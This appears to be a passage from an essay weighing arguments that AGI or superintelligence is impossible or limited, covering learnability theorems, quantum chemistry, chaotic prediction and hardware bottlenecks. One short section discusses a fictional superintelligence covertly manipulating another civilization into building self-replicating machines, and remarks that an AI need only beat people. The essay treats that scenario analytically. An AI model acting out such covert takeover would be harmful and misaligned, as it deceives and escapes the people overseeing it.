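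Guerzhoy also applies the proof to tasks that computers have already learned. The mathematics stays the same if we replace "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a large collection that researchers use to test image recognition. Yet neural networks learned to label those photographs well in 2012. A defender could object that ImageNet is a fixed collection, whereas the theorem concerns how difficulty grows. Guerzhoy's second example answers this objection. The task is to learn whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale. There are about 10^1,888 possible pictures of 28 × 28 pixels in 256 shades of grey, and vastly more at larger sizes, but the rule is easy to learn at any size.

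The theorem's low standard makes the mismatch with real behaviour easy to see. Suppose the situation is everything a writer has written so far, and the only behaviour that counts is the writer's next word. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, random guessing succeeds once in 50,000 tries, while a program that always guesses "the" is right about once in twenty. Even if that program did no better than chance in every other kind of situation, it would beat chance overall, provided that people spend a reasonable share of their time writing English. Such a program is worthless as an AI, but in the hard cases of Perfect-vs-Chance no fast method can reliably find even that slight an advantage. Learning to behave very much like a person might still be intractable, but showing that would need a different proof.

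### Attempts to close the gap

Van Rooij and colleagues could argue that human behaviour is so varied that it amounts to an arbitrary distribution. They stress that people can apply any belief to any new problem, whereas a chess program has a fixed board and fixed rules. Guerzhoy replies that varied behaviour can still have structure. For example, people playing chess make legal moves, and people talking seldom produce strings of random letters. He writes that a proof that human behaviour is "almost" arbitrary would be highly interesting, but nobody has given one. Anyone attempting it would first have to define the distribution of human behaviour mathematically.

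The theorem covers only distributions that an efficient process can generate, and Guerzhoy thinks van Rooij considers this restriction significant. But the restriction is too weak to help, because a short program can generate endless gibberish that no human would utter.

A more promising repair would look for a part of human behaviour that is provably unlearnable. With pen and paper, people can carry out almost any procedure, including encryption. If somebody enciphers every message with a secret key, no learner can predict the output from the messages alone. Guerzhoy answers that this isn't a natural learning problem, and that the difficulty may vanish if the data include the intermediate steps or a program for the cipher. A human-level machine also only has to be able to use a cipher with its own key, as a person would, not predict what someone else will write with a key it has never seen.

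Any repair must also deal with inductive bias, a learner's built-in preference for some patterns over others. Networks designed for images, for example, detect the same small features everywhere in a picture, which suits photographs but wouldn't help with arbitrary data. According to Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch site on language and literature that reported a talk by van Rooij, the result holds "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Engineers make such assumptions whenever they choose a design. Guerzhoy concedes that nobody knows which biases would suit AGI and that perhaps nobody ever will. He claims only that whether human behaviour is learnable remains an open question.

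Van Rooij and her colleagues do not appear to have answered him in print. In their 2026 review, *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, van Rooij and Guest repeat the theorem without mentioning his objection and write that the sun will die before machine learning produces AGI. Van Rooij and her colleagues did soften one claim. In a preprint, they wrote that AI systems "cannot possibly" approximate human behaviour in any reliable way, but in the published article they wrote that such systems "cannot realistically" do so in a reliable and domain-general way. They also allowed, in a footnote to the preprint, that these systems may imitate people on "well-circumscribed tasks". That concession is consistent with performance on ImageNet, but it does not supply the missing fact about human behaviour as a whole.

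*Intractability in Cognitive Science Further Problems for Mechanism* (2025), an essay on a philosophy blog, describes an older result by some of the same researchers. Patricia Rich, Ronald de Haan, Todd Wareham and van Rooij found that working out which mental processes produce a person's behaviour is intractable even with complete and error-free observations, and in some cases impossible for any program. This could be a serious problem for psychologists, but it matters less to engineers, because many different programs can produce the same behaviour and a machine that only has to match that behaviour can use any of them.

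### Children and evolution

A natural objection to the theorem is that children learn to behave like people within about twenty years, from a limited number of examples, using brains that evolution produced. Both learning and evolution are physical processes, and neither had astronomical resources in the sense the theorem requires.

Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that a child starts with a human brain, which prepares it to learn what humans do, and that nobody would expect the same brain to learn every distribution a computer could generate. This is surely true, but it supports Guerzhoy's argument. If a learner with the right starting point can master human behaviour, the human distribution is tractable for that learner, and engineers lack that starting point.

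They have a better answer to the objection that evolution produced human behaviour. Dr. Ingenia must reproduce a specific target, whereas evolution had no target and human behaviour is whatever it happened to produce. The success of evolution therefore doesn't show that anyone could reproduce human behaviour on purpose. Evolution also took so long that it doesn't tell us what a company can do by 2040.

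But this answer depends on AGI having to reproduce human behaviour in particular. A machine that can do accounts, repair boilers and run a research project would match people at those jobs even if its conversation and mistakes were quite unlike theirs. Engineers can train such a machine partly by rewarding good results, as they did with AlphaGo Zero, instead of by sampling what people do. The theorem covers only the reproduction of human behaviour. If the goal is to match people's abilities instead, evolution is relevant again, because it shows that a blind process can produce some kind of general intelligence, although it doesn't show how long a deliberate search would take.

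### Training a network of three units

A much older theorem can be used to test how well hardness proofs predict what engineers will achieve. In 1992 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest published a proof that training a neural network with only three units is NP-complete.

Each unit in their network multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the results, and switches on if the total passes a threshold. A single unit is easy to train if it can do the task at all. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar (2026) give the classic guarantee in *The Mathematics of AI Winters*, a study of why two early waves of AI research stalled. Suppose a line separates the two groups of examples, and the nearest example is a distance γ from it. The simplest training rule then makes at most (R/γ)² mistakes before it finds a separating line, where R is the distance from the origin to the farthest example. With R = 10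 and γ = 1, the rule makes at most 100 mistakes, however many examples there are.

But a single unit can't do much. For example, it can't control a staircase light with a switch at each end, which is on when exactly one switch is up. The unit must stay off when both switches are down, so its threshold is above zero. Either switch alone must push the total past the threshold, so both together push it further, and the unit comes on when it should be off. Three units can control the light. One detects that at least one switch is up, another detects that both are, and an output unit comes on if the first is on and the second is off.

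Blum and Rivest proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network with two units feeding a third has weights that classify every example in a given list correctly. Engineers have since trained networks with billions of weights, so the proof would have been a poor forecast of how neural networks would fare. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar note that the theorem concerns the worst case and doesn't imply that the training problems people meet in practice are hard. It does show that we can't expect training to find a solution with realistic resources just because the network can represent one.

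The difficulty also depends on limiting the network to three units. If a network may have one hidden unit for each example, training requires no search. Each hidden unit can recognize one example exactly, and the output unit turns on for examples in the "yes" group. This removes the obstacle that Blum and Rivest identified, but the network only memorizes its examples and would do poorly on new ones, so extra size alone does not solve the problem of learning. Engineers also accept a few errors, and they use units that respond gradually, as gradient descent requires.

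### Entropy and Kolmogorov complexity

Some unrefereed papers claim that AGI is mathematically impossible, on the basis of entropy or Kolmogorov complexity. The entropy arguments hold that in some open-ended situations more information does not reduce a machine's uncertainty, so it can never settle on an answer. A record's Kolmogorov complexity, or description length, is the size of the shortest program that produces it. No program can calculate this for every record. If a short program could, a slightly longer one could use it to find and print the first record that no program under a million bits can produce. But that longer program would itself be well under a million bits, which is a contradiction. So no machine can always find the simplest pattern in its data. The main objection to these arguments is that people face the same limits. A scientist settles for the simplest explanation she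 can find, and a person who faces endless uncertainty eventually makes a choice. To rule out a human-level machine, the papers would have to show that the limits don't apply to brains, and a proof about entropy or description length cannot show that.

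## How far any mind could predict the physical world

Limits that people share with computers can still rule out a near-omniscient machine. Even a machine that knows every relevant law of nature may fail to predict what will happen, because the calculation may take too long, small errors in its data may grow until the answer is useless, or it may never have received the evidence it needs.

### The exponential wall

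Schrödinger's equation governs the electrons in ordinary matter, and so in principle nearly all of chemistry. Its solution, the wave function, assigns a number to every possible arrangement of the electrons. Suppose we divide a small box into 10 points in each direction. A single electron can be at any of 1,000 points, so its wave function is a list of 1,000 numbers. Two electrons need a million numbers, because they repel each other and the number for one electron at a given point depends on where the other is. For N electrons and K points per dimension, the length of the list is

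K^(3N)

The smallest unit of table salt, one sodium atom and one chlorine atom, has 28 electrons. With 10 points per dimension, the list of values describing them has 10^84 entries, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. At 31 electrons the list reaches 10^93 entries, Bremermann's limit for a computer as heavy as the Earth, and a caffeine molecule has 102 electrons.

The physicist Walter Kohn called this the "exponential wall" in his *Nobel Lecture* (1999). He assumed a more economical description than a grid, with as few as three adjustable numbers per dimension. A computer that could handle a billion of these numbers could still describe only six electrons, and better methods might raise that to about 20. A hundred electrons would need 3^300 numbers, or about 10^143, and Kohn foresaw no advance in computing that could handle so many.

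The state-count argument seems to have found a real example here. No ordinary computer can hold the full description, yet every grain of salt settles into the right state without effort. (A quantum computer could hold the list for 28 electrons in about 280 perfect quantum bits, but it would still have to find the right list.)

Kohn instead argued that the wave function of more than about a thousand electrons is not a legitimate scientific concept, because nobody could calculate or record it. Suppose a chemist describes a ten-electron molecule with 99 per cent accuracy. For 100 such molecules together, the accuracy is 0.99^100, or 37 per cent, and for 1,000 it is 0.004 per cent, so by this measure the description is almost entirely wrong. But Kohn pointed out that such a wave function can still give a very accurate energy, because the energy depends on only a few variables at a time. Chemists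 want to know a molecule's energy and shape, and have no use for the 10^84 numbers themselves.

### Working with the density alone

Density functional theory (DFT), for which Kohn shared the 1998 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, replaces the wave function with the electron density, the average amount of electron charge at each point. On the grid of 10 points per dimension, the density is a list of 1,000 numbers, however many electrons there are. Before DFT, physicists thought that only the far more complicated wave function could describe such a system completely, as Zangwill recounts in *The education of Walter Kohn* (2014).

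In 1964 Kohn and Pierre Hohenberg proved that the density is enough. Their proof concerns the ground state, the arrangement of the electrons with the lowest energy. Suppose that two different sets of nuclei, A and B, had ground states with the same density. If we put B's electrons, arranged as they are, into the field of A's nuclei, their energy changes by some amount D. This amount depends only on the density, because it is the charge at each point multiplied by the change in the field there. The result cannot be as low as A's own lowest energy, so

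E_A < E_B + D

Exchanging A and B in the same argument gives E_B < E_A − D. Adding the two inequalities gives E_A + E_B < E_A + E_B, which is impossible. So each density belongs to only one set of nuclei, and in principle it determines everything else about the system.

A year later, Kohn and Lu Sham turned the proof into a practical method. They replaced the real electrons with imaginary ones that don't interact with each other and move in a shared field, chosen so that their total density matches that of the real electrons. The computer starts with a guessed density, calculates the field, solves Schrödinger's equation for one electron at a time, adds up the results to get a new density, and repeats until the density stops changing. For salt, this requires 28 lists of 1,000 numbers instead of one list of 10^84.

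The difficulty has moved into one term of the energy, called the exchange-correlation functional, which accounts for how electrons avoid each other. Kohn and Hohenberg proved that an exact formula for it exists, but nobody knows the formula, and Kohn noted that its definition leads back to a search through full wave functions. In 2009 Norbert Schuch and Frank Verstraete proved that an efficient way to calculate it exactly for every system would also solve every problem in NP. That is a worst-case result, so real molecules may be much easier, but it makes a fast, exact method for all of them unlikely.

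In practice, physicists use approximations, the simplest of which is the local-density approximation (LDA). It treats the electrons at each point as if they belonged to a uniform gas of the same density. Kohn reported that it typically gives the lengths of chemical bonds to within about 1 per cent and the energy needed to break up a molecule to within 10 to 20 per cent.

LDA does much worse on the band gap, the range of energies that electrons in a material cannot have. The band gap determines the colour of an LED and which light a solar cell can absorb, and LDA often gives half the true value or less. A more elaborate method called GW is much more accurate, but in 2006 van Schilfgaarde, Kotani and Faleev found that even a careful version was off by roughly 8 per cent for diamond and 11 per cent for zinc oxide.

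The extra accuracy also takes longer. The time for LDA grows roughly as N³ and the time for GW as N⁴. If LDA takes a minute for 100 electrons, and we ignore other differences between the methods, the times are:

| Electrons | LDA | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 1.9 years |
| 10,000 | 1.9 years | 19,000 years |

Both methods run in polynomial time, so a computer scientist would call them tractable. Faster hardware and better programs shorten all these times, but a polynomial-time method can still be too slow to use.

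### What learned approximations have gained

A more intelligent machine might find better approximations, and machine learning already has to some extent. *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning* (Luise, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes Skala, a Microsoft neural network that replaces the exchange-correlation formula. The researchers trained the current version on about 400,000 energy differences, most of which they calculated with slow but very accurate wave-function methods.

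Chemists' usual standard for a reliable prediction is an error of 1 kilocalorie per mole. At room temperature, an error that size in a reaction's energy barrier changes its predicted speed about fivefold. On a standard collection of 55 tests, Skala's weighted average error was 2.80 kilocalories per mole, compared with 3.23 for the best conventional formula tested, which belongs to a slower class. For the energy needed to separate small molecules into atoms, Skala's average error was 0.92 on the 183 molecules of the kind it had trained on, and 1.23 when the researchers added 17 with a more complicated electronic structure.

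Skala is an advance because chemists had long assumed that better accuracy required a slower type of formula. But it was not the most accurate on every test. Its error on the relative energies of different 60-atom carbon cages was 8.16, more than three times that of B3LYP, a formula from the early 1990s. The tests cover molecules made of the more common elements, so they provide little evidence about how well Skala predicts band gaps in crystals. *Beyond the Ground State* (2026), which tests Skala on molecules in excited states, warns that learned formulas need careful checking outside the domain they were trained on.

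*Molecular Implementation of the Machine-Learned Skala Exchange-Correlation Functional in CP2K through GauXC* (2026) still describes the exchange-correlation term as "the principal uncontrolled approximation" in such work. "Uncontrolled" means that running the calculation for longer does not reduce the error, and nobody can tell in advance how large it will be. Nobody has shown how far a superhuman theorist could reduce it. AlphaFold did far better on proteins than most biologists expected, but that doesn't show how much improvement is possible on a different problem.

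The present accuracy is enough for many purposes. An engineer who wants a new material can run a fast, rough calculation on 10,000 candidates and discard the worst 90 per cent, use a slower method to cut the remaining 1,000 to 100, and test those in the laboratory. Many will fail there, as Luise and colleagues acknowledge, but the engineer needs only one that works.

### Twelve bounces

Some predictions fail even though the calculation is easy. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) gives an example that needs only school geometry. Three round disks stand in a triangle on a flat, frictionless table, and a ball bounces between them without losing speed. Each disk has a radius R of 2 centimetres, and the gap L between any two is at least 5 centimetres.

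Imagine two balls on parallel paths a tiny distance d apart. They hit the same disk at slightly different places, and because the disk is round, its surface there faces in slightly different directions, which differ by an angle of at least d/R. The bounce doubles this, so the balls leave at an angle of at least 2d/R to each other. By the time they have crossed the gap, the distance between them is at least

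(2L/R) × d = 5d

The next bounce multiplies the distance by five again, and after N bounces the distance has grown by a factor of at least 5^N. Two balls that start one atom's width apart, at 10^-10 metres, are at least 10^-10 × 5^12 metres apart after 12 bounces, or 2.4 centimetres. If one is heading for the centre of a disk, the other misses the disk. Small errors grow exponentially like this in any chaotic system.

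Because the error grows so quickly, better measurement extends the prediction only a little. Someone who knows the ball's position to a tenth of a millimetre loses track of it after three or four bounces. Measuring a million times more precisely, down to the width of an atom, adds fewer than nine more bounces. Recording the ball's sideways position to that precision would take only about 28 bits, but no instrument on a real pinball table can measure the last few.

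The uncertainty principle would allow predictions of about 22 bounces for an 80-gram pinball moving at a metre a second. Heninger argues that the principle makes a precision finer than an atom impossible, but that is too strict for something as heavy as a pinball. Atoms on the surfaces of the ball and disks are uneven and always jiggling, which presumably brings the practical limit back towards 12. Both limits are low, and they are the same for any mind.

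### The weather two weeks ahead

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz ran into the same problem in 1961, when he restarted a computer simulation of the weather using numbers from a printout. He typed in 0.506 where the computer had stored 0.506127, and within a couple of simulated months the weather no longer resembled the original run.

Day-to-day weather forecasts are now useful for up to about ten days. In 2019 Fuqing Zhang and colleagues used two leading weather models to estimate how many days better measurements could add. Cutting the errors in the starting data to a tenth added up to five days, and they put the ultimate limit in the middle latitudes at about two weeks.

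The geometry of pinball sets no limit on how far ahead you can predict, because each fivefold gain in precision lets you predict another bounce. The atmosphere is different because small disturbances grow faster than large ones. In the standard theory of turbulence, a swirl half as wide takes about 63% as long to turn over. If measuring swirls of one size extends the forecast by a day, measuring those half as wide adds another 0.63 of a day, the next size down adds 0.4, and so on. These gains total only 2.7 days, however fine the measurements become.

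AI has made weather forecasts faster and somewhat better, but it has not clearly moved the limit on how far ahead they can reach. In 2023 DeepMind's GraphCast, a neural network trained on about 40 years of past weather, beat the best conventional ten-day forecast on 90 per cent of the measures its developers tested, and took under a minute to run. Its successor GenCast produces a range of possible outcomes up to 15 days ahead. Since February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run its own AI model alongside its conventional one.

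Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim challenged the two-week limit in 2025. They adjusted the starting data for GraphCast until its forecasts matched what had later happened, and found that the adjusted forecasts still had some skill after 30 days. However, no forecaster could make these adjustments in advance, because they depend on knowing the later weather. Some of them also made up for faults in GraphCast, since they helped a second AI model far less. In 2023, Tobias Selz and George Craig found that an AI weather model of this type fails to reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors, so tests with it would wrongly show that the weather is predictable without limit. The two-week limit is therefore a well-supported estimate that has not been proven, but nobody has successfully forecast daily weather far beyond it in practice.

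Some features of chaotic systems are still predictable. Nobody can forecast whether it will rain in London on a given day next July, but that July will almost certainly be warmer than the January before it. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* allows that a superintelligence might find such patterns where people have missed them, but it could not recover the details that chaos has made unpredictable.

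### Controlling what nobody can forecast

Heninger concluded that there is a limit to how well anyone can play pinball, as well as to how well anyone can predict it. On the forum LessWrong, readers of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* objected that a limit on prediction doesn't imply a limit on skill. Good players catch the ball on a flipper and send it up a ramp that returns it to them, so they rarely have to predict a chaotic path. Heninger had also described this strategy as a way of avoiding the chaos. One reader quoted the writer Gwern, who says that professionals can keep a ball in play for days and stop mainly because they get tired.

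A controller can also correct errors before they grow. Suppose a machine could measure the position of the ball between the disks to within a tenth of a millimetre and nudge it after every bounce. The error would reach about half a millimetre before each correction, so the machine could keep the ball there indefinitely, even though it could not predict the path of an untouched ball beyond the fourth bounce. Fusion reactors rely on the same principle. The hot gas inside them is turbulent and would escape almost at once, but fast electronics keep adjusting the magnets that hold it.

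Instability can even help a controller, because a small push has a large effect. In the early 1980s NASA engineers wanted to send an old satellite, ISEE-3, to a comet, although it had little fuel left. They used small, well-timed burns to steer it past the Moon five times, and the Moon's gravity produced most of the change in its course. The satellite reached the comet in 1985.

All of these controllers can observe the system and act on it faster than errors grow. Nobody can do that with the atmosphere. The LessWrong discussion includes the argument that if one flap of a butterfly's wings can cause a hurricane, another could prevent it, but identifying that flap would require a forecast that is impossible to make. A more practical suggestion in the same discussion is to stop subsidizing houses on exposed coasts, which would reduce the damage from hurricanes without any need to predict them.

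This reply matters a great deal to the question of how powerful a machine could become, since power often depends on control. But it does not show that a near-omniscient machine is possible, because such a machine is supposed to know what will happen without intervening.

### Three frames of a falling apple

Other predictions fail because nobody has the necessary facts. Even with an exact solution of Schrödinger's equation, nobody could predict the band gap of a particular block of silicon without knowing what impurities it contained.

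The best-known claim that a superior mind would need very few facts comes from *That Alien Message*, a 2008 story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI. In the story, people much cleverer than us notice that stars have begun to flicker in a pattern. They receive about four million bits in a month and a half, then more every ten years, and use them to work out the physics of the universe the signal came from. Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used his evidence very inefficiently. He writes that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity "by the time it had seen the third frame of a falling apple".

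Yudkowsky accepts that, as with the computer in the sealed room, n bits of evidence can distinguish among at most 2^n equally likely hypotheses, so twenty good yes-or-no questions can pick out one in a million. If two of those hypotheses predict the same answers, they remain equally likely however long anyone thinks about them. A surprising answer may rule out far more than half the possibilities, but on average an answer cannot rule out more than half.

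A webcam frame of 640 × 480 pixels with 24 bits each holds about 7 million bits, so three frames hold 22 million. The equations of general relativity might fit in a few thousand, so the webcam provides enough raw bits to meet this limit, but those bits also have to be relevant to the question. The blogger titotal, a computational physicist who wrote a long reply to Yudkowsky, points out that a 400-megapixel photograph taken with the lens cap on contains almost no information about the room.

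titotal grants that the frames would reveal quite a lot. A patch of red pixels moves together, and the points near its centre shift further than those near its edge, which suggests a solid object turning in three dimensions. Three frames are also just enough to show that the apple is speeding up. After that, each further frame adds less. Once the machine knows that the apple accelerates steadily, frame 2,001 tells it almost nothing that the first 2,000 did not.

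What the frames don't contain is evidence that masses attract each other. Two apples of 100 grams each, half a metre apart, pull on each other with a force of

G × 0.1 × 0.1 / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10^-12 newtons

where G is the gravitational constant. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder. In the fifteenth of a second that three frames cover, this attraction would move each apple by about 6 × 10^-14 metres, less than a thousandth of the width of an atom. (titotal's figure for the acceleration is ten times too low, but the correct one is just as invisible.) Nor could the machine see that gravity weakens with distance. Over a metre of height, the Earth's pull changes by about three parts in ten million.

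Many other theories fit the frames equally well. The camera might be in an accelerating spaceship, the ground might pull on everything with a constant force, or objects might simply speed up unless something stops them. Newton's explanation requires an unseen body about 10^25 times heavier than anything in the picture. Physicists chose general relativity over Newton's theory using evidence such as a drift in Mercury's orbit of 43 arcseconds (about a hundredth of a degree) a century, which took generations of telescope observations to establish.

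titotal had illustrated the essay with a picture of an apple and another of some grass, and revealed near the end that both were computer graphics. The programs that drew them contained neither Newton's law nor Einstein's. Since the same pixels can come from a world without either theory, they cannot prove that one of them is true.

### Replies to titotal

The most obvious defence of Yudkowsky is that he made a weaker claim than the one titotal attacked. He wrote that general relativity would be a hypothesis under consideration, perhaps not the leading one, while titotal took him to mean that the machine would give it a fairly high probability. A machine that lists possible laws of physics from the simplest upwards would eventually reach general relativity, but it would do so without using any observations, so on this reading seeing the apple contributes very little.

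Some defenders argue that general relativity is simpler than it looks, because Einstein's equation is a single short line to a mind as familiar with curved spaces as we are with flat ones. How much this helps depends on how the machine weighs simplicity. In Solomonoff induction, the scheme Yudkowsky has in mind, each extra bit in a theory's shortest description halves its starting probability. A theory 1,000 bits longer than its rival therefore needs evidence that favours it by a factor of 2^1,000 to become equally probable. Newton's theory is probably shorter than general relativity, and a rule that everything in the picture accelerates downwards at the same rate is shorter still. Yudkowsky acknowledges that the scheme requires infinite computing power, so no physical machine could follow it exactly.

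One of titotal's observations helps the other side. titotal notes that two apples of different mass fall side by side instead of towards each other, and counts this as evidence against Newton for a machine that has never heard of the Earth. But Einstein started from the fact that everything falls at the same rate, as it would in an accelerating spaceship, when he developed general relativity. A very good theorist might see the same implication. Einstein also needed to know how light behaves, though, which he had learned from decades of other people's experiments.

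The picture may contain further clues. Defenders mention shadows, the bending of light in water drops, and the fact that any world with cameras must have laws that allow chemistry and life. A superintelligence could learn more from these than titotal allows, although a webcam records only three broad bands of colour, too few to reveal the fine structure of light. Nobody can say exactly how much an ideal reasoner could extract. The computer graphics still refute the strongest version of the claim, because no reasoner can recover from a picture something that played no part in making it.

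titotal admits that a real AI would not face this test. It could read about general relativity in a textbook, since people have already done the experiments.

### What experiments buy

A machine that lacks evidence can gather it by running experiments designed to distinguish between the remaining hypotheses. In 1798 Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between lead balls by hanging small ones from a wire, placing others of about 160 kilograms beside them, and enclosing the apparatus to keep out draughts. No collection of videos of falling apples could replace that measurement, but a machine with a laboratory could repeat it in an afternoon.

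A fast mind would probably choose better experiments and need fewer of them, but it could not speed up the events it needed to observe. General relativity predicts that light passing close to the Sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds, twice as much as Newton's theory predicts. Astronomers could check this only during a total eclipse, so they had to wait until 1919. Cells still take hours to divide, and a drug meant to work for ten years takes ten years to test fully.

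This affects how we judge stories in which a superintelligence succeeds on its first attempt. In Yudkowsky's story, a clever civilization works out the aliens' biology by calculation, sends instructions to their laboratories, and gets them to build tiny machines that build better ones, all before the aliens suspect anything. Each stage depends on an untested prediction about matter. If five independent predictions each have an 80 per cent chance of being right first time, the chance that all five are right is 33 per cent. Experiments between the stages would raise that chance, but they take time, and other people might notice them.

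That argument counts against one kind of plan but offers limited reassurance about the others. A participant in the pinball discussion wrote that an AI doesn't need to beat physics, only people. People also act on approximate knowledge. For example, they designed an mRNA vaccine in about two days, although testing and approving it took most of a year.

### Ways around a proven limit

A proof of impossibility applies only to the problem as stated. LessWrong readers listed ways to get a high score at pinball that no theorem about bouncing balls rules out, such as steering the ball with a magnet, opening the back of the machine, or faking a photograph of the scoreboard.

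Trying every possible 128-bit key for the AES cipher is hopeless, but in 2005 Dag Arne Osvik, Adi Shamir and Eran Tromer recovered the whole key to an encrypted disk after monitoring the computer for 65 milliseconds. A program that runs AES may look up numbers in tables, and the key affects which entries it needs. The researchers ran their own program on the same machine and timed its memory accesses, which revealed the entries AES had just used. The attack relied on information leaking from that computer, not on a weakness in the cipher's mathematics.

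Someone who claims that a machine could never do something has to consider every route to the result, including ones nobody has thought of yet. But even a route that relies on leaked information works only if the leak contains enough evidence. A password of ten random letters and digits has about 4 × 10^15 possibilities, so finding it takes about 52 bits of information. A week of conversation with the owner may supply none of that information, while a note stuck to the owner's screen supplies all of it. Nothing in the world yet holds a usable record of the weather on a given street a year from now, so no leak could reveal it.

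## Whether real hardware can supply what is needed

Even if no law of physics rules out a human-level machine, somebody has to build the chips, connect them and pay for the electricity. Tim Dettmers, who in 2015 estimated that the brain performs 10^21 FLOP/s, thinks the effort will fail at this stage. He works at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI and is best known for methods that let large neural networks run on less hardware. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), he argued that chips have almost stopped improving and that AI will soon stall with them. His argument starts from the distance that data have to travel inside a computer, rather than from a count of brain states.

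### Why fast arithmetic is not enough

A processor does its arithmetic in one place and keeps most of its numbers in another. Smaller transistors make the arithmetic more efficient, but the processor still has to move the numbers. Processors therefore keep recently used numbers close by, in small memories called caches. All the caches use the same technology, but the bigger ones are slower because they are further from the arithmetic units. Dettmers writes that memory now fills almost the whole area of a chip, and that a manufacturer could easily fit 10^19 FLOP/s on one chip, but it wouldn't be useful because no memory could supply the numbers fast enough.

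A calculation with a recent model shows how large the problem is. Mistral Large 4, an open model released in October 2026, uses 49 billion of its weights for each token it produces. Each weight takes one multiplication and one addition, so a token takes about 10^11 FLOPs. The H100, a graphics chip (GPU) that Nvidia introduced in 2022, performs about 10^15 FLOP/s, which would be enough for 10,000 tokens a second. But the chip must also fetch the 49 billion weights from memory for every token. At one byte per weight, and with a memory that delivers 3.35 × 10^12 bytes a second, it can produce only about 68 tokens a second. (This supposes, generously, that one chip can hold the whole model.)

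The chip can recover much of the loss by processing many users' requests at once, because each weight it fetches can be used for several of them. Dettmers points out that large models are therefore cheap to run only for companies with very many users.

Dettmers also thinks that better network designs will not help much. Nearly all language models are transformers. One part of a transformer works on each token separately, and another part, called attention, brings in information from the other tokens. He considers this about the simplest way to combine local calculation with moving information over long distances, and calls the design "close to physically optimal", but he gives no proof. A design could be the best known way to move numbers around present chips and still do far more calculation than its task requires.

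### Gains that work only once

According to Dettmers, chips reached their best performance for the money in about 2018, and manufacturers have since relied on improvements that they can make only once. The clearest example is using less precise numbers. A chip that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers can do roughly twice as many calculations with the same circuits, and 4-bit numbers double the rate again. Two-bit numbers would have only four possible values, and one-bit numbers can't be shortened any further. Manufacturers have also added circuits for multiplying large tables of numbers and placed stacked memory close to the processor. Dettmers expected the remaining gains, from better ways of connecting racks of chips, to run out in 2026 or 2027.

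2018 looks too early if we measure performance per watt instead of per dollar. With 16-bit numbers, Nvidia's V100, from 2017, performs 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s on 300 watts, and the H100 performs about 10^15 on 700 watts, which is more than three times as much per watt. Both chips have the special multiplying circuits and the stacked memory, so those features don't explain the gain. But the H100 also costs several times as much, and Dettmers meant performance per dollar.

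Dettmers next argues that linear progress needs exponential resources. Suppose a model improves by the same amount each time its developers use ten times as much computation. Five such improvements require 100,000 times as much. While chips became exponentially better at the same price, he says, developers hardly noticed, because the falling price of computation offset their growing need for it. Once chips stop improving, developers have to pay the full price of every tenfold increase. He expected this scaling to become physically infeasible after one more year, or perhaps two.

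Dettmers finds the same pattern in other fields. Physicists have built larger and more expensive accelerators, but the results have mostly ruled theories out. New ideas in a mature field tend to refine old ones, so each adds less than the last. He concludes that a self-improving machine would also gain less from each improvement, so it might fill gaps in what machines can do but could not set off a runaway increase in its own intelligence.

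He thinks that human intelligence has also reached a physical limit, because a pregnant woman could not digest enough food to support two larger brains. Even if this is true, the limit doesn't apply to a data centre, because its owners can give it more power.

### A demanding definition

Dettmers counts a machine as AGI only if it can also do physical work. A machine that could do every kind of mental work but could not fold a shirt would fail his definition, although it would meet the usual one. He thinks robots will have little effect because collecting data about the physical world is expensive, specialized machines already outperform general ones in factories, and unloading his own dishwasher takes him only two minutes. These are mostly reasons why people might not buy a general-purpose robot, and they don't show that nobody could make one.

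In forum comments from about 2020, Dettmers used another strict definition, under which AGI had to respond like a competent person and never make "silly" mistakes. He called this physically impossible on ordinary computers. He argued that silicon circuits would overheat if they were packed in three dimensions as densely as a brain, and that spreading them over more chips would not help enough because communication between chips would slow them down. But he did not think hardware ruled out AGI if it was allowed to make stupid mistakes and only had to solve problems better than people on average. He roughly agreed with a colleague's forecast of when that kind of AGI would arrive.

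### Fu's reply

Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, answered Dettmers within days. Fu is also a vice-president of Together AI, which sells computing for training and running AI models, so his employer benefits if customers believe more computing is worth buying. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), which summarizes his case, reports that large training runs often use only about 20 per cent of the arithmetic their chips could perform, and that models answering users often use less than 10 per cent. Fu thinks better software and training in 4-bit numbers could yield the next tenfold gain in performance.

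The calculation for Mistral Large 4 suggests why so much capacity goes unused. A chip that produces 68 tokens a second for one user is using only 0.7 per cent of its arithmetic capacity, which would allow 10,000. The idle circuits are waiting for data, so the spare capacity Fu describes is partly the same problem that Dettmers described. Fu and Dettmers disagree about how much of it programmers can fix.

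The higher utilisation in Fu's first point would postpone Dettmers's limit but not remove it. Raising utilisation from 20 per cent to 100 would multiply the useful computation by five, and a more realistic rise to 40 per cent would only double it. In recent years the computation used to train the largest models has grown about fourfold a year, so even a fivefold gain would cover about 14 months of growth.

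Fu also argues that models lag behind hardware. Developers need months to install new chips and more months to train on them, so the models people were using in late 2025 had been trained on older chips. Clusters of more than 100,000 of the latest GPUs had hardly begun to produce results. If Fu was right, models should have kept improving in 2026 even if chip designers invented nothing new.

Progress can also come from software alone, as Dettmers's own research shows. *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* (Dettmers, 2026) describes a small open model that solved almost none of the problems in SWE-bench, a test in which programs fix bugs in real software. The model was bad at copying the names of the functions it tried to look up. When Dettmers matched each wrong name to the most similar real one, the score rose from 0 to 7 per cent, and making sure that the model always finished its commands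 correctly raised it to 14. Neither repair changed the model or the chips. Further repairs brought the score to 24 per cent, against 25 for OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o.

In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Dettmers notes that two small Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, came close to the best models with far fewer resources. He takes this as a warning to companies that have spent heavily on hardware. Their results are also a reason to doubt that a shortage of hardware will stop progress.

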